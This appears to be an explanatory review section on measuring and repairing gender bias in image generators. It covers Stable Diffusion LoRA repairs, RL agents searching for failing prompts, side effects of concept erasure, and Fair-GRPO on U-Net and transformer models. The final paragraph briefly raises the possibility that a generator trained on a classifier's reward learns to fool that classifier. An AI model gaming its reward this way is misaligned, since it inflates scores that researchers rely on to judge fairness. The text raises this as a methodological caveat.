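On that definition, only about 0.13% of the score moved in Stable Diffusion, which would hardly be a shift. The number could mean something different under another definition.

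### An adapter for Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which a U-Net uses to predict the noise to remove. The U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the picture to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it.

To repair it, Sagar and colleagues first collected better pictures from another generator, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They put the worst combination into all 21 base prompts, added words for male or female, and gathered equal numbers of pictures of men and women. They then trained a LoRA adapter on these pictures for four epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The adapter leaves each existing weight table *W*<sub>0</sub> frozen and adds *BAx* to its output, where *x* is the layer's input. *A* condenses the input into a few numbers, and *B* turns these into a correction for every output.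 How many numbers *A* produces is called the rank. In the simplest case, a rank of 1, *A* is a single row *a* and *B* a single column *b*, so the correction is

$$BAx=(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The correction has the same direction for every input, and its size depends on how much the input overlaps with *a*. The same mechanism causes spillover in a last-layer repair. Sagar and colleagues say that LoRA helps the model keep its prior knowledge, but the images it generates can still change when *W*<sub>0</sub> is frozen. If the inputs for "artist" and "scientist" overlap, an adapter trained on artists will also change the images of scientists.

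LoRA makes a repair easy to undo or weaken. Averaging the old and repaired weights, as Ilharco and colleagues did, multiplies *BA* by the share α given to the repaired weights, so α = 0 restores the original generator. The adapter fits only this generator's weight matrices, so using it on another generator would require a conversion like the one LoRA-X performs.

After the repair, the ratio of men to women in the pictures fell from 1.65 to 1.16, which means men went from 62% to 54% of the people whose gender was clear. With about 250 clear pictures from each version, a drop of this size would just reach statistical significance at the usual 95% level. Pictures in which a viewer could not easily tell the gender, because of poor quality or a hidden face, became 43% less common.

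These two results may be connected. As an invented example, say 1,000 pictures from the original generator show 454 men, 275 women and 271 people of unclear gender. If the repair only makes 117 of the unclear people recognisable as women, the ratio of men to women falls from 1.65 to 1.16 and the number of unclear pictures falls by 43%, even though the number of recognisable men stays the same. Publishing all three counts would show whether this happened.

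The improvement in quality also has two possible sources, because the adapter was trained on pictures that were both balanced and made by DALL-E 3, a newer and better generator. Training a second adapter on DALL-E 3 pictures with the original share of men would separate the effect of the balance from that of the style.

After fine-tuning, the combination with the highest failure score changed from (distinct, artist, research center) to (distinct, scientist, corporate office). However, the training run used the label "unique artist", and the sample training pictures show unique artists. If the whole training set did too, the repair targeted a combination close to the worst one, and any improvement for "distinct artist" came from generalisation.

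Sagar and colleagues measured a generation time of about 1.5 seconds per picture. At that speed, a developer could make 100 pictures for each of the 27 combinations in just over an hour. Counting men and women separately for each combination would also reveal imbalances that cancel out in the overall ratio. If the generator drew only women as artists and only men as scientists, that ratio could still be a perfect 1.

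An experiment with one generator and 27 combinations can show that a small adapter can shift the balance for prompts like those it was trained on, but it provides little evidence about prompts for nurses, athletes or families. It also covers only a small part of the range in which a generator can fail. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of v1-4, on 439,467 combinations of an object with up to two attributes, making 25 pictures of each. The generator's success rate was below 80% for 247,430 of these combinations. Some of these failures may be errors by the model that judged the pictures, which agreed with people on only about 85% of attributes, but even half as many would be far too many to repair one at a time.

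### Three search agents and three worst combinations

In October 2024, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake extended the search on Stable Diffusion v1-4 in *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models*. The language model GPT-4o wrote the base prompts, which increased their vocabulary from 61 to 1,310 different words. It also scored how poorly each picture matched its prompt. The plots show average rewards instead of softmax scores, so an improvement under one combination no longer raises the values of the others.

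They compared the original search agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), with agents trained by two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. The PPO and A2C agents sample combinations from learned probabilities.

| Agent | Highest failure count | Total reward | Entropy of its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 812 | 362,130 | 1.67 |
| PPO | 26 | 444,624 | 5.95 |
| A2C | 47 | 437,238 | 5.60 |

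Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. The failure plots seem to cover 64 combinations (four attributes, four professions and four places), so the maximum entropy would be 6 bits. PPO's choices were therefore almost as even as random ones, yet its total reward was 23% higher than DQN's. If the agents had the same number of tries, DQN had settled on combinations that were less bad than average.

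The three agents also found different worst combinations in the same unrepaired generator. Judging by the list of words, DQN chose a visionary mathematician in a research center, A2C a dynamic mathematician in the same place, and PPO a visionary entrepreneur in a think tank. The search itself may therefore be the reason the worst combination changes after a repair.

The 812 failures appear to be only those that DQN found under the combination it chose most often. If the first study counted failures the same way, its counts measure how often the agent returned to one weakness. That would explain why the classifier counts looked too low to be totals, and would make the agent's lead over random search on Stable Diffusion, 85 failures to 31, less impressive.

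The follow-up reports the same fall in the ratio, from 1.65 to 1.16, and the same 43% drop in unclear pictures as the first study. However, it lists ten epochs of training and a batch size of 4, whereas the first study lists four epochs and a batch size of 2. Two different training runs are unlikely to give identical results, so Sagar and colleagues probably carried the earlier numbers over, and the follow-up's figures shouldn't count as a replication.

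### Effects on neighbouring and unrelated prompts

A repair that makes an image generator draw more women as artists could also make it draw more women as nurses. If nine in ten of the nurses it draws are already women, this would worsen the imbalance. The repair could also make the generator draw a woman when the prompt asks for a male artist. Testing for these side effects requires prompts close to the repaired ones, some naming other professions and some stating the gender.

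The best evidence of harm to neighbours comes from concept erasure, which changes an image generator so that it no longer draws a particular thing. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" also affected pictures of red buses. In the same paper, erasing "car" did not erase "red car", so a repair can also be too narrow.

Erasing a concept can weaken similar concepts even when the change is limited to the part of the picture where the concept appears, according to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). The damage also depends on what the generator learns to draw instead. Many methods replace an erased concept with something generic, such as "a photo". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that closely related concepts that are not synonyms make better replacements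 and do less harm to other concepts. By that standard, balanced pictures of artists are a sensible target for a gender repair, since the generator still has to draw artists.

Tests on unrelated prompts are more reassuring but often small. *LightFair* (2025) reduced bias by fine-tuning the text encoder, then compared the old and new generators on 16 prompts from real users, about such things as dogs, roses and the Grand Canyon. Both generators made six pictures per prompt from the same random noise, and the matching pictures were almost identical. Using the same noise is a good design for the same reason as testing two classifiers on the same photographs. But even if a repair harms none of 16 randomly chosen prompts, it could still harm up to 17% of all such prompts (at 95% confidence). The test also provides little evidence about prompts similar to the repaired ones, where harm is more likely.

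### From U-Nets to transformers

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a transformer in place of the U-Net. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why many bias repairs don't carry over to them. In a U-Net, the picture features draw on the text through separate cross-attention layers, which leave the text features unchanged. The U-Net's bottleneck also gives developers a convenient place to adjust what the picture will show. The newer transformers have no bottleneck, and they process text and picture together, so each can change the other in every layer. Methods that edit the bottleneck or the cross-attention layers therefore can't be applied to them.

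*RespoDiff* (2025) introduces a method that works on the U-Net's bottleneck, so for the transformer Flux-mini the researchers had to apply it to the text representations instead. They report that it still greatly reduced gender bias, though some would call the changed version a different method. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes its method as working across architectures, but limits that claim to diffusion models with a U-Net.

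Searching for bias seems to carry over more easily. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that writes prompts that don't name a gender but are likely to produce mostly men or mostly women. It needs a separate gender classifier trained on each generator's internal activity. On Flux, the prompts meant to favour men produced 68% men, while those meant to favour women produced 40% women. The researchers didn't have enough computing power for a full search on the transformers, so they may have missed stronger biases.

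The most direct test of one repair on both designs is by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*. They trained LoRA adapters with a rank of 32 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a U-Net, and on the transformer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their method, Fair-GRPO, uses reinforcement learning and needs no balanced pictures from another generator. It makes *N* pictures of a prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender, age group and race of each person. For gender, a picture of group *k* earns

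$$r_k=\ln\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of pictures of that group. If 18 of 24 pictures show men, each man earns −1.10 and each woman +1.10, and at 12 of each the reward is zero. The score of a picture thus depends on the whole batch, which avoids the problem of rating bias in a single picture. A penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour.

The training prompts were neutral, while many test prompts contained words such as "aggressive", "poor" or "professional". The score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the groups are more evenly represented. It combines the result for neutral prompts with a near-worst result for the added words.

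| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.655 | 0.521 |
| UCE (direct edit of attention weights) | 0.651 | 0.577 |
| Balancing Act (steering with an extra network) | 0.664 | 0.579 |
| Fair-GRPO | 0.788 | 0.677 |

Fair-GRPO improved both generators. The U-Net's score rose by 0.19 for neutral prompts and 0.08 for the near-worst words, while the transformer's rose by 0.09 and 0.19 respectively. The transformer had more room to improve on the near-worst words because it started at 0.37, compared with 0.64 for the U-Net. UCE helped only the transformer, so a developer who had tried it only on the U-Net would have rejected it.

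Fair-GRPO probably transfers better than the methods that use the bottleneck because it needs only attention layers, which both designs have. The repair also worked on words that were not in its training prompts, although the sentences around them came from the same family of templates.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer directly on a collection of faces, which is closer to what Sagar and colleagues did. This raised the score to 0.619, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and their aesthetic rating fell from 5.79 to 5.34. With Fair-GRPO, the rating fell only to 5.76 and the match with the prompts improved slightly. Every prompt in the benchmark is for a picture of a single person, so the benchmark can't show whether either repair harmed pictures of other things.

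The same classifiers supplied the training reward and the test score. In a separate test, they correctly identified gender, age and race together for about 90% of people. A generator trained on their reward could learn to make pictures that they misjudge, which would raise both the reward and the score. Chen and colleagues take the parallel rise in reward and score as a sign that this did not happen, but only people or an independent classifier could confirm it.
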